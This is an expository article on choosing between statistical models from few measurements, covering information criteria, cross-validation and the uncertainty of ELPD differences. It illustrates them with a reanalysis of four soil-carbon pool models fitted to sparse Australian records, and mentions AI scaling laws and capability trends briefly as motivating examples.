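# Choosing between models from a few measurements: soil carbon, AI scaling laws and AI capability trends

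## How information criteria and cross-validation choose between models

In statistics, model selection means choosing among several formulas for the same data. The choice is hardest when there are few data points. A soil scientist who wants to know how much carbon a field will hold in ten years may have a dozen measurements from the past twenty years. Someone forecasting the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) may have a dozen AI models whose test scores can be compared. A straight line, a parabola and an S-shaped curve can all pass close to a dozen points and then diverge soon after the last one, so the forecast depends on which curve is chosen.

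In soil science, simpler models have sometimes predicted better. Davoudabadi, Pagendam and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling and predicting soil carbon sequestration*, found that a model with three carbon stores forecast two sparse Australian records better than a model with the usual five. AI forecasters choose curves for both scaling laws and capability trends, and the measurements behind the two are produced differently.

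A scaling law is a formula for how an AI model's loss or test score changes with the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the amount of data it was trained on, or the computation used in training. For a language model, loss is the average penalty for errors in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. A capability trend is a curve through the measured ability of AI models against their release dates. A laboratory fitting a scaling law can choose the scales at which it trains models, and can train another model to fill a gap in the range. A forecaster fitting a capability trend can test more of the old models, but has to wait for new ones to be released.

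Interpolation is prediction within the range of dates or scales that the measurements cover, and extrapolation is prediction outside that range. People fit scaling laws and capability trends largely to extrapolate, either to a training run bigger than any in the data or to a future year. Most selection methods measure something closer to interpolation, and this mismatch causes much of the difficulty in choosing between models.

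### Over-fitting

Any measurement mixes signal with noise. A curve with more adjustable numbers can fit the points more closely, but partly by fitting noise that will not recur, which is called over-fitting. A polynomial with fourteen coefficients passes exactly through fourteen points, whatever process produced them. In *When a good fit can be bad*, Pitt and Myung warn that a model can fit closely because of properties that have nothing to do with its resemblance to the process under study. They argue that models should be selected for generalizability, which means how well a model's fit carries over to other data from the same process.

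There is an exact formula for how much a least-squares fit understates its error on new data. Suppose the curve has the right shape and p coefficients, and the errors are independent with variance σ². Then the expected average squared error is σ²(1 − p/n) on the n points used in the fit and σ²(1 + p/n) on fresh measurements at the same n dates. With fourteen points, a straight line (two coefficients) has an expected error of 0.86σ² on the old data and 1.14σ² on the new, while a ten-coefficient polynomial has 0.29σ² and 1.71σ². Each added coefficient lowers the error on the old data and raises it on the new, so the gap between them, 2pσ²/n, widens. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) point out in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* that some loss of accuracy on new data is to be expected even when the family of curves contains the true one.

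### Four information criteria

An information criterion adds a penalty for the number of parameters to the model's misfit, and the analyst chooses the model with the lowest total. The misfit is −2 ln L, where L is the likelihood, the probability density that the model gives to the whole data set when its parameters have their best-fitting values. In the formulas below, k is the number of parameters estimated from the data and n is the number of measurements.

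The oldest of the four is the Akaike information criterion, for which the standard reference is Akaike (1974), in *A New Look at the Statistical Model Identification*:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates a model's prediction error on new data from the same source as the old. With many data, the best-fitting values of a model's k parameters fit the old data better than the true values do, by k/2 units of log likelihood on average, because they have adapted to the noise. On new data, the fitted values do worse than the true ones, again by k/2 on average. The log likelihood on the old data therefore overstates the log likelihood on new data by k on average, and Akaike's convention of multiplying by −2 turns this into a penalty of 2k.

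With few data the argument breaks down, because the penalty is then too small. Hurvich and Tsai worked out a correction for small samples in 1989:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

The extra term shrinks toward zero as n grows, but at n = 14 it is substantial and rises steeply with k. AICc is undefined for a curve with thirteen parameters fitted to fourteen points, because the denominator is zero.

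The Bayesian information criterion, which Schwarz derived in 1978, looks like a variant of AIC with a different multiplier:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

BIC resembles AIC but has a different target. It approximates −2 times the log of the marginal likelihood, also known as the evidence for a model, which is the probability density of the data averaged over all the parameter values the model allows, each weighted by its prior probability. If two models start out equally credible, half the difference in their BICs approximates the log of the odds between them, so a difference of 2 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Gelman and colleagues leave BIC out of their comparison because of its different target, and note that a complicated model can predict well, with a low AIC, and still have a poor BIC. BIC can still be useful to a forecaster, but when it disagrees with AIC, the reason is often only that the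 two criteria measure different things.

The fourth criterion, WAIC, belongs to Bayesian statistics, where a fit produces a whole distribution of plausible parameter values (the posterior) instead of a single best set. Watanabe introduced it in 2010. It starts from the log of the density that the posterior, taken as a whole, gives to each observation. From the sum of these logs it subtracts an effective number of parameters:

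WAIC = −2 (lppd − p_WAIC)

lppd = Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | y)

p_WAIC = Σᵢ Var(ln p(yᵢ | θ))

Here y is the data set, yᵢ is one observation in it, θ is the parameters, and Var is the variance over the posterior. A parameter adds about 1 to p_WAIC if the data alone determine it, about 0 if the prior alone does, and a value in between if both contribute. This suits models such as those of soil carbon, where expert knowledge constrains many parameters in advance and simply counting parameters would overstate the model's flexibility.

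WAIC also has weaknesses on small data sets. In *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) compared it with exact leave-one-out cross-validation, which it approximates, on examples including eleven measurements of the speed of a biochemical reaction. WAIC's typical error was 0.46 units of log density, against 0.20 for a rival approximation. They also found WAIC unreliable whenever a single observation contributes more than 0.4 to p_WAIC. A more important limitation for forecasting, which Gelman and colleagues observe, is that WAIC concerns predictions only at values of the explanatory variable that already occur in the data, which for a trend over time are past dates.

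### A line or a parabola through fourteen points

For fourteen measurements taken at equal intervals, with independent Gaussian errors of constant size, −2 ln L equals n ln(RSS/n) plus a constant, where RSS is the residual sum of squares, the total squared distance between points and curve. Fitting a straight line means estimating three parameters, the intercept, the slope and the variance of the errors. A quadratic adds a fourth, the curvature, which raises the AIC penalty by 2, the BIC penalty by ln 14, or 2.6, and the AICc penalty by 4.0, from 8.4 to 12.4.

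The quadratic is preferred only if its extra parameter lowers n ln(RSS/n) by more than it raises the penalty. With n = 14, this means RSS must fall by more than 1 − exp(−rise/14), where "rise" is the increase in the penalty. The threshold is 13% for AIC, 17% for BIC and 25% for AICc. A conventional significance test of the curvature at the 5% level is stricter, requiring a fall of about 31%.

Counting the error variance as a parameter affects the comparison under AICc but not under AIC or BIC, where it adds the same amount to both curves' scores. An analyst who leaves it out of AICc gets a penalty rise of 3.3 and a threshold of 21%. Which criterion is strictest also depends on n. BIC has a heavier penalty than AIC from eight observations upward. For this pair of curves, AICc is the strictest of the three at n = 14, but BIC becomes stricter than AICc at 22 observations.

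With these thresholds, when the truth is a straight line, an analyst will still choose the quadratic in about 22% of data sets using AIC, 16% using BIC and 8% using AICc. But an analyst using a stricter criterion is also more likely to miss real curvature. Suppose that, one full record length past the last measurement, the true curve lies eleven standard deviations of the noise away from the best straight line through the record. That would be an enormous forecast error, yet with fourteen points an analyst would miss the curvature about two times in three using AICc and about two times in five using AIC.

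None of the penalties depends on how far ahead the forecast is. They depend only on k and, for AICc and BIC, on n. Each criterion therefore selects the same model whether the forecaster wants to predict the next measurement or one fourteen intervals later.

How much the choice between a line and a quadratic matters depends on the date being predicted. With equally spaced dates, the fitted quadratic and the fitted line differ by c(u² − 16.25), where c is the fitted curvature and u is the time from the middle of the record. The second column of the table shows this difference when the quadratic lowers RSS by 13.3%, which makes the two curves tie on AIC. It is in units of the quadratic's residual standard deviation. The other two columns show each curve's expected squared error in predicting a new measurement if the true trend is a straight line, in multiples of σ².

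| Date of the prediction | Gap between curves that tie on AIC | Squared error of the line | Squared error of the quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last measurement (14) | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Next interval (15) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Half a record further (21) | 4.5 | 1.9 | 11.3 |
| A full record further (28) | 11.0 | 2.9 | 59.0 |

An unnecessary curvature term does little harm at the end of the record, but one full record length later it multiplies the expected squared error by twenty. Leaving out a real bend does just as much harm at that distance, so the table doesn't justify always choosing the line. It shows that two models with equal or nearly equal scores on an information criterion can give forecasts that differ by far more than the noise in the data.

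### Cross-validation and ELPD

In cross-validation, the analyst fits the model to part of the data, predicts the part left out, scores the prediction, and repeats with other divisions of the data. This method needs no separate penalty for complexity, because a curve that fits the noise in one part will predict the other part badly.

The usual score in Bayesian work is the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the observed value. The sum of these scores over the held-out observations estimates the expected log predictive density, or ELPD, and higher is better. The log score depends on a forecast's stated uncertainty as well as its centre. A Gaussian forecast with a standard deviation of 1 scores −0.9 if the observation lands on the centre, −2.9 if it lands two units away and −18.9 if it lands six units away. A vaguer forecast with a standard deviation of 3 scores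 −2.0, −2.2 and −4.0 in the same three cases. The vaguer forecast scores about 1 lower when the observation lands on the centre but about 15 higher when it lands six units away, so a single surprising observation can decide a comparison.

Dividing AIC or WAIC by −2 puts it on the same scale as ELPD, so a lead of 2 in AIC or WAIC corresponds to a lead of 1 in ELPD.

Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out each observation in turn:

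ELPD_LOO = Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

where y₋ᵢ is the data set without observation i. With large data sets it agrees with the information criteria that aim at prediction: AIC matches the version that uses best-fitting parameter values, and WAIC matches the Bayesian version above.

Leave-one-out cross-validation can overstate how well a model forecasts a trend over time. When the analyst holds out the 2021 measurement, those of 2020 and 2022 stay in, so the model only has to fill a gap. *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) measured this effect. In simulated series of 200 observations, leave-one-out overstated the accuracy of one-step forecasts for every type of model except a constant one, and especially for models with a trend. On 98 yearly water levels of Lake Huron, it gave an ELPD of −88.9, compared with −93.5 for forecasts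 made only from earlier years. A bias of 4.6 units wouldn't change the ranking of the candidates if it were the same for all of them, but the simulations suggest that the bias differs between models and is especially large for those with a trend, which are the kind AI forecasters use.

The honest sequence comes from leave-future-out cross-validation, also called expanding-window cross-validation. The analyst fits the model to the first L observations, scores its forecast of the next M, extends the window by one observation and repeats until the data run out:

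ELPD_LFO = Σ ln p(observations i + 1 to i + M | observations 1 to i), for i from L to N − M

One-step forecasting on a series of N observations yields N − L scores, where L is the minimum window, the number of observations used for the first fit. L has to be large enough for the model to have learned something, and Bürkner and colleagues leave its value to the analyst's judgement of the data. The choice is difficult on a short record because a larger L makes each fit more reliable but leaves fewer scores to compare. With fourteen observations and L = 8, there are six scores. These scores also tend to favour simple models, since the first forecast uses eight points while the real one will use all fourteen. A detailed model that needs twelve points to give stable estimates will get poor early scores that have little bearing on how well it forecasts from all fourteen.

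Leave-future-out cross-validation is the only method here that includes the forecast distance, M, so a forecaster who cares about four steps ahead can score forecasts at that distance. But the length of the record limits M, and fourteen years of data can't be used to score a forecast fourteen years ahead. Even with N = 14, L = 8 and M = 4, there are only three scores, and they overlap because each forecast covers three of the same observations as the one before.

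The method is also related to BIC. If L = 0 and M = 1, every observation is forecast one step ahead, with the first forecast made from the prior alone, and the leave-future-out sum exactly equals the log marginal likelihood, which BIC approximates. The sum then includes early forecasts that a larger L would discard. These are based on little or no data and so depend mostly on the prior, which helps explain why the marginal likelihood is so sensitive to the prior.

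Computing time used to be an objection to leave-future-out, since every step needs a new fit and a Bayesian fit can take hours. Bürkner and colleagues devised a shortcut that reweights an existing fit and refits only when the weights become unstable, which cut computing time by a factor of roughly 25 to 100 in their experiments. The exact method takes seconds for a simple curve through a dozen points, but computing time still determines the choice of method for slow-to-fit models on long records. Davoudabadi, Pagendam and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of biologically mediated decay rates on modelling soil carbon sequestration*, used leave-future-out for two short soil records and WAIC, which needs a single fit, for a long one.

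### The standard error of a difference in ELPD

A lead in ELPD means little without some idea of how easily chance could have produced it. Vehtari and colleagues give the usual calculation. Because both models face the same held-out observations, the analyst subtracts the two scores observation by observation. This gives m differences d₁ to d_m, whose sum is the lead. The standard error of the lead is

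SE = √(m × V)

where V is the sample variance of the differences, with m − 1 in the denominator. Pairing the scores removes the variation that comes from some observations being hard for both models. In their example of radon levels in 919 Minnesota houses, a model that included the uranium in the local soil led a model without it by 10.2, with a standard error of 5.1. If the error is roughly Gaussian, a lead of two standard errors gives the uranium model a probability of about 98% of being the better predictor.

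This is reasonable to say with 919 observations but not with six. Suppose that curve A beats curve B by 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 2.1 on six successive forecasts. A's total lead is 3.0 with a standard error of 2.0, so A is 1.5 standard errors ahead. If we drop the last forecast, which favoured A most, the lead falls to 0.9, but the standard error falls proportionally more, to 0.4, which puts A more than two standard errors ahead. Removing the strongest evidence for A makes its lead look more certain, because that one large difference had inflated the estimate of the spread.

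Six differences give only a rough estimate of their standard error. Even if they are independent and Gaussian, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard error runs from 0.6 to 2.5 times the calculated one. Real differences seldom meet those conditions. Vehtari and colleagues caution that the terms are not strictly independent, because they come from fits to overlapping data, and that their distribution can be highly skewed.

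Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, studied how far the standard error formula goes wrong. They simulated 2,000 data sets at each of several sizes from 16 to 1,024 observations and compared two nested regressions, one with a term that the other lacked. They used thousands of further simulated data sets to find out which regression predicted better. The calculated standard error was mostly too small when there were fewer than about 100 observations or the extra term had little effect. Six held-out points are fewer than the 16 in their smallest data sets. No change to the formula can remove the problem entirely, because earlier work proved that no estimate of this variance is unbiased in general.

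An outlier that neither model can account for biases the estimated difference in their predictive performance, and can even give it the wrong sign. The recommended response is to check and improve the models before comparing them.

The standard error of one model's estimated lead over another is least trustworthy when the two make nearly the same predictions, because the error in the lead is then strongly skewed. Sivula and colleagues proved that in a simple regression where the extra term has no real effect, this skewness persists however large the sample. They also argue that the analyst loses little by picking the wrong one of two such models. That is surely right for interpolation, but a forecaster can't assume it when extrapolating. The tied line and quadratic differ by less than one standard deviation of the noise at the end of the record, but by eleven standard deviations one record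 length later.

These results concern leave-one-out cross-validation. In leave-future-out cross-validation, the first score comes from a model fitted to few observations and the last from one fitted to nearly all of them, so the differences in score between models are not repeated draws of the same quantity. Sivula and colleagues expect this to matter little for long series and leave the size of the effect to further research. For forecasts M steps ahead, Bürkner and colleagues suggest computing the standard error from every Mth score, so that the forecast periods don't overlap. In the example with fourteen observations, a first window of eight and forecasts of four steps, that leaves one score, which is too few to estimate a variance.

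With a dozen measurements, a standard error can be used to show that one model's lead is unreliable, but not that it is reliable. When no model is clearly best, Sivula and colleagues recommend averaging the candidates, with weights chosen for the accuracy of the combined predictions, rather than picking one. Like Vehtari and colleagues, they also warn against using cross-validation to pick one model from a large number, since the top score among many is partly due to luck.

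### Assumptions

All of these methods assume that the process that produced the old data will also produce the new data. AIC, AICc and WAIC also assume that the new measurements will be at the same dates or scales as the old ones, or at others drawn from the same range. The Gaussian formulas used for the line and the quadratic require independent errors with equal variance and no extreme outliers. AICc is exact only for linear models with such errors and is approximate for other curves.

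The parameter-count penalties in AIC and BIC also assume that the data can determine every parameter. If two parameters can compensate for each other, counting both overstates the model's flexibility, and the large-sample theory behind the count no longer applies. WAIC and cross-validation can handle this case. Leave-future-out cross-validation drops the assumption that new dates resemble old ones. However, it assumes that whichever model best forecast one or a few steps ahead from shorter past records will also forecast best as far ahead as the forecaster needs.

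## Two sparse soil-carbon records and four models of them

A farmer who increases the carbon in a field's soil can sell carbon credits for it. But soil sampling is slow and expensive, so the farmer usually has only a few measurements and needs a model to fill in the rest. A landowner who relies on a poor model can sign a contract to store carbon without knowing how risky it is. In *Innovative approaches in soil carbon sequestration modelling for better prediction*, Davoudabadi, Pagendam and colleagues (2024) compared four models on sparse records from two Australian research sites, Tarlee and Brigalow, and chose among them with leave-future-out cross-validation. The scores are the same as in the 2021 version by Davoudabadi and colleagues, and that version's supplement gives the equations, priors and results for each year.

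Tarlee lies 80 km north of Adelaide and has a Mediterranean climate. Researchers monitored three fields there from 1978 to 1997. One grew wheat continuously, another combined wheat with fallow, and the third combined wheat with pasture. The researchers sampled the full top 30 cm of soil only in 1979, 1985 and 1996. Brigalow is a research station in semi-arid, subtropical Queensland, where a catchment cleared of forest in 1982 grew wheat and some sorghum for the next 18 years. It has a monitoring site on each of three soil types. Both records include crop measurements as well as soil carbon, and both have gaps of several years between soil-carbon measurements.

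### Carbon pools and RothC

Straw, microbes and charcoal in soil all contain carbon, but they break down at very different speeds. Modellers therefore divide soil carbon into pools and treat each pool as decaying at a single rate.

The best-known scheme is RothC, the Rothamsted carbon model, which Jenkinson and colleagues published in 1987. It divides soil carbon into five pools. Dead plant matter enters the soil as either decomposable or resistant plant material. In RothC's standard calibration, decomposable material decays at a rate of 10 per year, so half is gone in 25 days, and resistant material decays at 0.3 per year, so half is gone in a little over two years. When either decays, part of the carbon escapes as carbon dioxide and the rest becomes microbial biomass or humus. Microbial biomass decays at 0.66 per year, with a half-life of about a year, and humus at 0.02 per year, with a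 half-life of 35 years. The fifth pool, inert organic matter, is largely charcoal and does not decay.

Davoudabadi and colleagues wanted to know whether this much detail helps when measurements are scarce, so they merged some of the pools. The table shows the four resulting models. The parameter counts come from the list of quantities that the fitting procedure varies at Tarlee, including those for crop growth.

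| Model | Pools | Parameters at Tarlee | Soil measurements it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pool | All soil carbon together | 17 | Total carbon |
| Two-pool | Decaying carbon; inert carbon | 18 | Total, inert |
| Three-pool | Plant matter and humus; microbes; inert carbon | 23 | Total, inert |
| Five-pool | The five pools of RothC | 33 | Total, inert, humus, particulate |

Particulate carbon is a laboratory fraction that the five-pool model treats as the two plant pools plus the microbes. Davoudabadi and colleagues did not include a four-pool model because they thought it would be too similar to the five-pool model.

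### The equations

The one-pool model has a single equation for soil carbon. If X(t) is the stock in year t, in tonnes per hectare, then

X(t) = [X(t − 1) e^(−K) + I(t)] × e^(η(t))

Here K is the yearly decay rate, I(t) is the carbon that plants add during the year, and η(t) is a random disturbance with mean zero that represents everything the equation leaves out.

The input I(t) depends on the crop and on how much of it the farmer removes. Suppose a wheat crop has 6 tonnes of dry matter per hectare above ground and the farmer removes 2.5 tonnes as grain. The remaining 3.5 tonnes of straw and about 3 tonnes of roots are 45% carbon, so the soil receives 2.9 tonnes of carbon per hectare. With K at 0.067 per year, the middle of its prior, a stock of 40 tonnes per hectare loses 2.6 tonnes over the year, so the field has a net gain of 0.3 tonnes. A farmer who cuts the crop for hay leaves only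 about a tenth of the above-ground growth on the field. In a fallow year there is no input, and the field loses the full 2.6 tonnes.

The two-pool model adds a constant, M, for the inert carbon. The three-pool model keeps M and also separates the microbes, B, from the main decaying pool, C:

C(t) = [C(t − 1) e^(−K_C) + I(t) + π_BC L_B] × e^(η_C(t))

B(t) = [B(t − 1) e^(−K_B) + π_CB L_C + π_BB L_B] × e^(η_B(t))

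L_C = C(t − 1)(1 − e^(−K_C)) and L_B = B(t − 1)(1 − e^(−K_B))

L_C and L_B are the amounts of carbon that decay in the main pool and the microbial pool during the year. Of the carbon that decays in the main pool, a share π_CB goes to the microbes and the rest escapes as carbon dioxide. Of the carbon that decays in the microbial pool, a share π_BC returns to the main pool and a share π_BB becomes new microbes. Total soil carbon is C + B + M.

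With these additions, the forecast loss of carbon is slower for any given K_C, because microbes recycle some of the decayed carbon within the soil. The carbon in a field without inputs also declines toward M instead of toward zero. Davoudabadi and colleagues reject any simulated history in which microbes make up more than 5% of total carbon, a limit based on expert knowledge.

Compared with the three-pool model, the five-pool model has four decay rates instead of two, eight transfer shares instead of three, and one more parameter for how plant inputs divide between the decomposable and resistant pools.

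### Hidden stocks, noisy measurements and priors

Nobody observes the stocks in these equations directly. Davoudabadi and colleagues treat them as hidden quantities in a state-space model, which combines equations for how the hidden stocks change with equations for how measurements scatter around them. For total carbon, the measurement equation is

ln Y(t) = ln(total stock in year t) + ε(t)

where ε(t) is Gaussian with a variance fixed at 0.025. That is an error of about 16%, so a field that truly holds 40 tonnes per hectare gives readings from 29 to 55 tonnes in 95% of samples. A range that wide can hide two decades of real change.

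A Bayesian fit also needs a prior distribution for each parameter, which Davoudabadi and colleagues took from earlier studies and expert opinion. Clifford, Pagendam and colleagues (2014) introduced this Bayesian treatment with the one-pool model so that predictions would reflect uncertainty about inputs, parameters and soil processes. *CQUESST* (2024) is a later model of the same kind, with six hidden quantities. Its equations also have multiplicative errors, which rule out the standard maximum-likelihood methods. A Bayesian fit avoids having to replace the equations with linear approximations.

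To fit a model, a computer proposes parameter values, simulates many possible histories of the hidden stocks, and keeps or rejects the values according to how well those histories match the measurements. Davoudabadi and colleagues ran four chains of 200,000 proposals for each fit. At the speed they report for the five-pool model at Tarlee, one chain takes about seven hours, and each forecast needed four new chains.

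### The forecast scores

The study compares the models by how accurately they forecast and applies no explicit penalty for the number of parameters. In a Bayesian fit, an extra parameter can worsen the forecasts even if it doesn't fit any noise. If the data leave the parameter uncertain, the forecast becomes wider and usually scores lower.

At Tarlee, the first fit used the first 12 years of the record, and the forecasts covered years 13 to 20. At Brigalow, the first fit used 13 years, and the forecasts covered years 14 to 19. Each forecast was for one year ahead, so the ELPD totals below (higher is better) come from eight forecasts at Tarlee and six at Brigalow.

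| Model | Tarlee | Brigalow |
|---|---|---|
| One-pool | −53.02 | −36.89 |
| Two-pool | −40.55 | −36.88 |
| Three-pool | −34.79 | −36.48 |
| Five-pool | −37.00 | −49.57 |

The three-pool model has the highest score at both sites. Davoudabadi and colleagues conclude that giving up some physical realism can improve predictions and that the usual five-pool models can over-fit sparse data. But they say they cannot be fully confident that the three-pool model is better than the one-pool or two-pool model at Brigalow.

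They attribute the five-pool model's poor result at Brigalow to the width of its forecasts. In years without measurements, the simulation has to generate the crop inputs as well as the soil processes, and with more pools the simulated histories spread further apart. They also say that the priors are less informative at Brigalow than at Tarlee. For example, the prior for the decay rate of resistant plant material has a standard deviation of 50% of its mean at Brigalow and about 14% at Tarlee.

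The five-pool model's forecast at Brigalow is too vague to be useful because the measurements constrain its parameters too little. This differs from over-fitting in the usual sense, which produces precise but wrong forecasts. The remedy also differs, since a better prior could narrow the forecasts without removing any pools.

### How firm the rankings are

The supplement gives a standard deviation for each score, such as 1.80 for the three-pool model at Tarlee and 1.18 for the five-pool model. These standard deviations measure the variation between the four simulation chains, so they show how much a score might change if someone reran the computation on the same data, but not how much it might change with data from eight other years.

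The printed standard deviations also appear to overstate the simulation noise. The standard deviation of each total is exactly the sum of the standard deviations for the separate years, which would be correct only if a chain that scored too high in one year did so in every year. If the simulation errors are independent from year to year, the 2.2-point lead of three pools over five at Tarlee has a simulation error of about 0.6, and even on the printed figures the error is only 1.1. Davoudabadi and colleagues reran these models with three chains in 2022 and found the same order, with leads of 2.6 at Tarlee and 14.9 at Brigalow. Simulation noise is therefore not the main source of doubt about the ranking.

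The number of forecasts is a much larger source of doubt. The study gives no standard errors for the differences between models, so the ones in the table below are new calculations from the yearly scores in the supplement, using the paired formula for the standard error of a lead. The last column shows each lead without the year that most favoured the three-pool model, with the standard error in brackets.

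| Three-pool model against | Lead | Standard error | Most favourable year | Lead without that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pool, Tarlee | 18.2 | 2.7 | 20 (3.7 points) | 14.6 (2.2) |
| Two pools, Tarlee | 5.7 | 1.4 | 18 (1.3 points) | 4.4 (1.3) |
| Five pools, Tarlee | 2.2 | 5.3 | 20 (4.6 points) | −2.4 (2.0) |
| One pool, Brigalow | 0.4 | 1.6 | 14 (1.2 points) | −0.8 (0.9) |
| Two pools, Brigalow | 0.4 | 1.6 | 14 (1.3 points) | −0.9 (0.6) |
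| Five pools, Brigalow | 13.1 | 9.5 | 19 (10.0 points) | 3.1 (1.2) |

At Tarlee, the comparison between three and five pools is undecided. The five-pool model scored higher in four of the eight years, the three-pool model scored higher in three, and they tied in one. The three-pool model is ahead overall, but without year 20 the five-pool model would be ahead.

The evidence against five pools is stronger at Brigalow, but weaker than a 13-point lead suggests. The three-pool model scored higher in all six years. If each year were a fair coin toss, one model or the other would win all six about 3% of the time, so there is some support for preferring the three-pool model. The size of the lead has much less support, because about 10 of the 13 points come from year 19 and the whole lead is only 1.4 standard errors. Without year 19, the lead is 2.5 standard errors, but only because removing that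 outlier shrinks the estimated error.

The study's strongest evidence is against the simplest model, which has one pool. At Tarlee, it scored lower than the three-pool model in all eight years, by a total of 6.7 standard errors. Even if the true standard error were twice the calculated one, the difference would still exceed three standard errors. The two-pool model also scored lower at Tarlee, by four standard errors. At Brigalow, however, the one-, two- and three-pool models are nearly tied, and the three-pool model would fall to third place without year 14.

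The study's main finding, that a simpler model beats the standard one, therefore rests mainly on the last forecast at each site. The five-pool model scored lowest on that forecast, even though it had the most training data for it. If a shortage of data were to blame, its earliest forecasts should have been the worst. Something about the final observations may explain the low scores.

### Whether the models faced the same observations

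Log scores are comparable between models only if the models predict the same measurements. The four soil models do not all have the same measurement equations. All of them include total carbon and the crops. The two- and three-pool models add inert carbon, and the five-pool model adds humus and particulate carbon as well. Davoudabadi and colleagues define the score on all of the next year's observations, and they do not restrict it, in the text or the supplement, to the measurements shared by all four models.

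If the extra measurements did enter the scores, the totals are not comparable, because the ranking of the models would depend on the choice of unit. Probability density is per unit of measurement, so expressing humus in kilograms per hectare instead of tonnes would lower the log score of each humus measurement by ln 1000, or 6.9. The difference between two models stays the same if both predict the measurement, but changes by 6.9 if only one does.

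This effect could be about as large as the five-pool model's shortfall against the three-pool model in year 20 at Tarlee, which was 4.6. The five-pool model assumes that measurements of humus and particulate carbon are very noisy, with variances of 0.1 and 0.9 on the log scale. Even if it forecast both hidden stocks perfectly, the two measurements would lower its score, calculated on that scale, by an average of about 1.6 per field, or 4.9 for three fields.

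The results also suggest that the extra measurements made little difference. In the six scored years at Brigalow, the one- and two-pool models never differ by more than 0.25, although the two-pool model has an additional equation for inert carbon. At Tarlee, if year 1 is 1978, the only full-depth soil sampling in the scored period was in year 19 (1996), when the five-pool model was only 0.45 behind.

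Year 20 would then be 1997, when all three fields lay fallow. Davoudabadi and colleagues list neither a crop nor a full-depth soil sample for that year, so it is unclear which observation produced the 4.6-point difference that puts the three-pool model ahead of the five-pool model at Tarlee.

The one-pool model's poor result at Tarlee is similarly puzzling. All four models have the same equations and priors for crop growth, so they should score about the same in a year with only crop measurements. At Brigalow, the models with one, two and three pools mostly do. At Tarlee, the two-pool model leads the one-pool model by 12.5 points, with a standard error of 3.1, although it adds only a constant stock of inert carbon. The prior puts that stock at about 4 tonnes per hectare. Exempting 4 tonnes from decay changes the forecast loss by less than 0.3 tonnes a year, while a single measurement of total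 carbon has an error of about 7 tonnes, so better forecasts of total carbon can hardly explain the 12.5-point lead.

The Tarlee scores might include shallower soil samples from other years and measurements of inert carbon, which the one-pool model does not predict. The one-pool fits also might not have converged. Their scores at Tarlee vary more between chains than those of any other model, and Davoudabadi and colleagues report convergence checks for Tarlee only for the three-pool model. The calculated scores are therefore clearly against the one-pool model, but the reason is uncertain. Rerunning the comparison with all four models scored only on total carbon and crops would resolve most of this uncertainty.

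### Decay rates that the data did not change

With so few soil measurements, the estimates of some of the most important parameters stayed close to their priors. Davoudabadi and colleagues compared prior and posterior distributions for the decay rates in the three- and five-pool models. The measurements provided a good deal of information about the decay rates of microbes and humus, but almost none about K_C, the decay rate of the main pool in the three-pool model, or K_D, the decay rate of decomposable plant material in the five-pool model.

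K_C largely determines how fast a field loses carbon when inputs fall. Its prior has a median of 0.067 per year and a 95% range of 0.052 to 0.085, or a half-life of 8 to 13 years. The prior compensates for the lack of data in the forecast if that range is right for these fields, but twenty years of records at Tarlee and Brigalow were not enough to correct the range if it is wrong.

The priors also affect the comparison between models. Davoudabadi and colleagues list the same narrow prior for the main decay rate in the one-pool model, where the pool contains all the soil's carbon, as in models where it excludes the inert part. A slower rate could compensate for the one-pool model's missing inert pool, but the prior gives little weight to much slower rates. The scores therefore rank each set of equations together with its priors, and a different prior could change the order.

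The five-pool model has a more serious problem of this kind. Its prior for K_D, the decay rate of decomposable plant material, is identical to its prior for K_C, so the decomposable pool keeps about 94% of its carbon from one year to the next. In RothC's standard calibration, that pool empties within months. At both sites, the priors even give resistant plant material a faster typical decay rate than decomposable material, the reverse of what the names imply. The posterior for K_D hardly moved from the prior, so the decomposable pool still decayed slowly after the model was fitted to the measurements. The model that lost the comparison is therefore a simplified relative of RothC with yearly steps, as Davoudabadi and colleagues describe it. Its scores are weak evidence against RothC with its usual rates and monthly steps.

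Someone selling carbon credits needs to know whether a field gained carbon over the whole period, and even a clear winner on one-year forecasts would not settle that. According to the three-pool model, the first two Tarlee fields lost 3.8 and 3.5 tonnes per hectare on average between 1978 and 1997, and the wheat and pasture field gained 7.1. In their 2022 follow-up, Davoudabadi and colleagues fitted a variant with the same three pools, in which decay speeds up as the microbes multiply. Its ELPD at Tarlee was −35.7, compared with −34.7 for the original in the same set of runs. That difference is far too small to choose between the models. Yet the variant's estimates for the three fields were gains of 1.9, 2.6 and 14.7 tonnes per hectare, so the models differ on whether the first two fields gained or lost carbon.

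## Longer soil records and the limits on what data can identify

The five-pool model may have forecast poorly at Brigalow because the record was too short. If so, it should catch up with a longer one. But it may also have parameters that this kind of data could never determine, and then extra years would help little.

In their 2022 follow-up, Davoudabadi and colleagues fitted three- and five-pool models to a record from Broadbalk, a field at Rothamsted in Hertfordshire, England, where researchers have grown wheat since 1843. They used data from six plots, covering 1852 to 2015. One plot has received 35 tonnes of fresh manure per hectare every year since 1843, one gets no fertilizer, and the other four have had various mineral fertilizers. These plots have more soil-carbon measurements than any others on the field, but the measurements are still sparse over time.

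### Microbe-dependent decay

The follow-up also tested a change to the models themselves. Instead of staying constant at K, the decay rate now depends on how many microbes there are to do the work:

decay rate = K × B / (0.05 × T)

Here B is the carbon in microbes, T is the total carbon that can decay, and 0.05 is the largest share of T that microbes may hold. At that limit, carbon decays at the full rate K. If microbes hold only 2.5% of the carbon, it decays half as fast, so a half-life of 10 years would become about 20 years.

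On the two short Australian records, this extra realism made forecasts worse in three of four comparisons, lowering the ELPD score by 1.0 to 3.9 units. It improved them only for the five-pool model at Brigalow, where the score rose by 5.2. All of these differences are uncertain because each site has so few forecasts.

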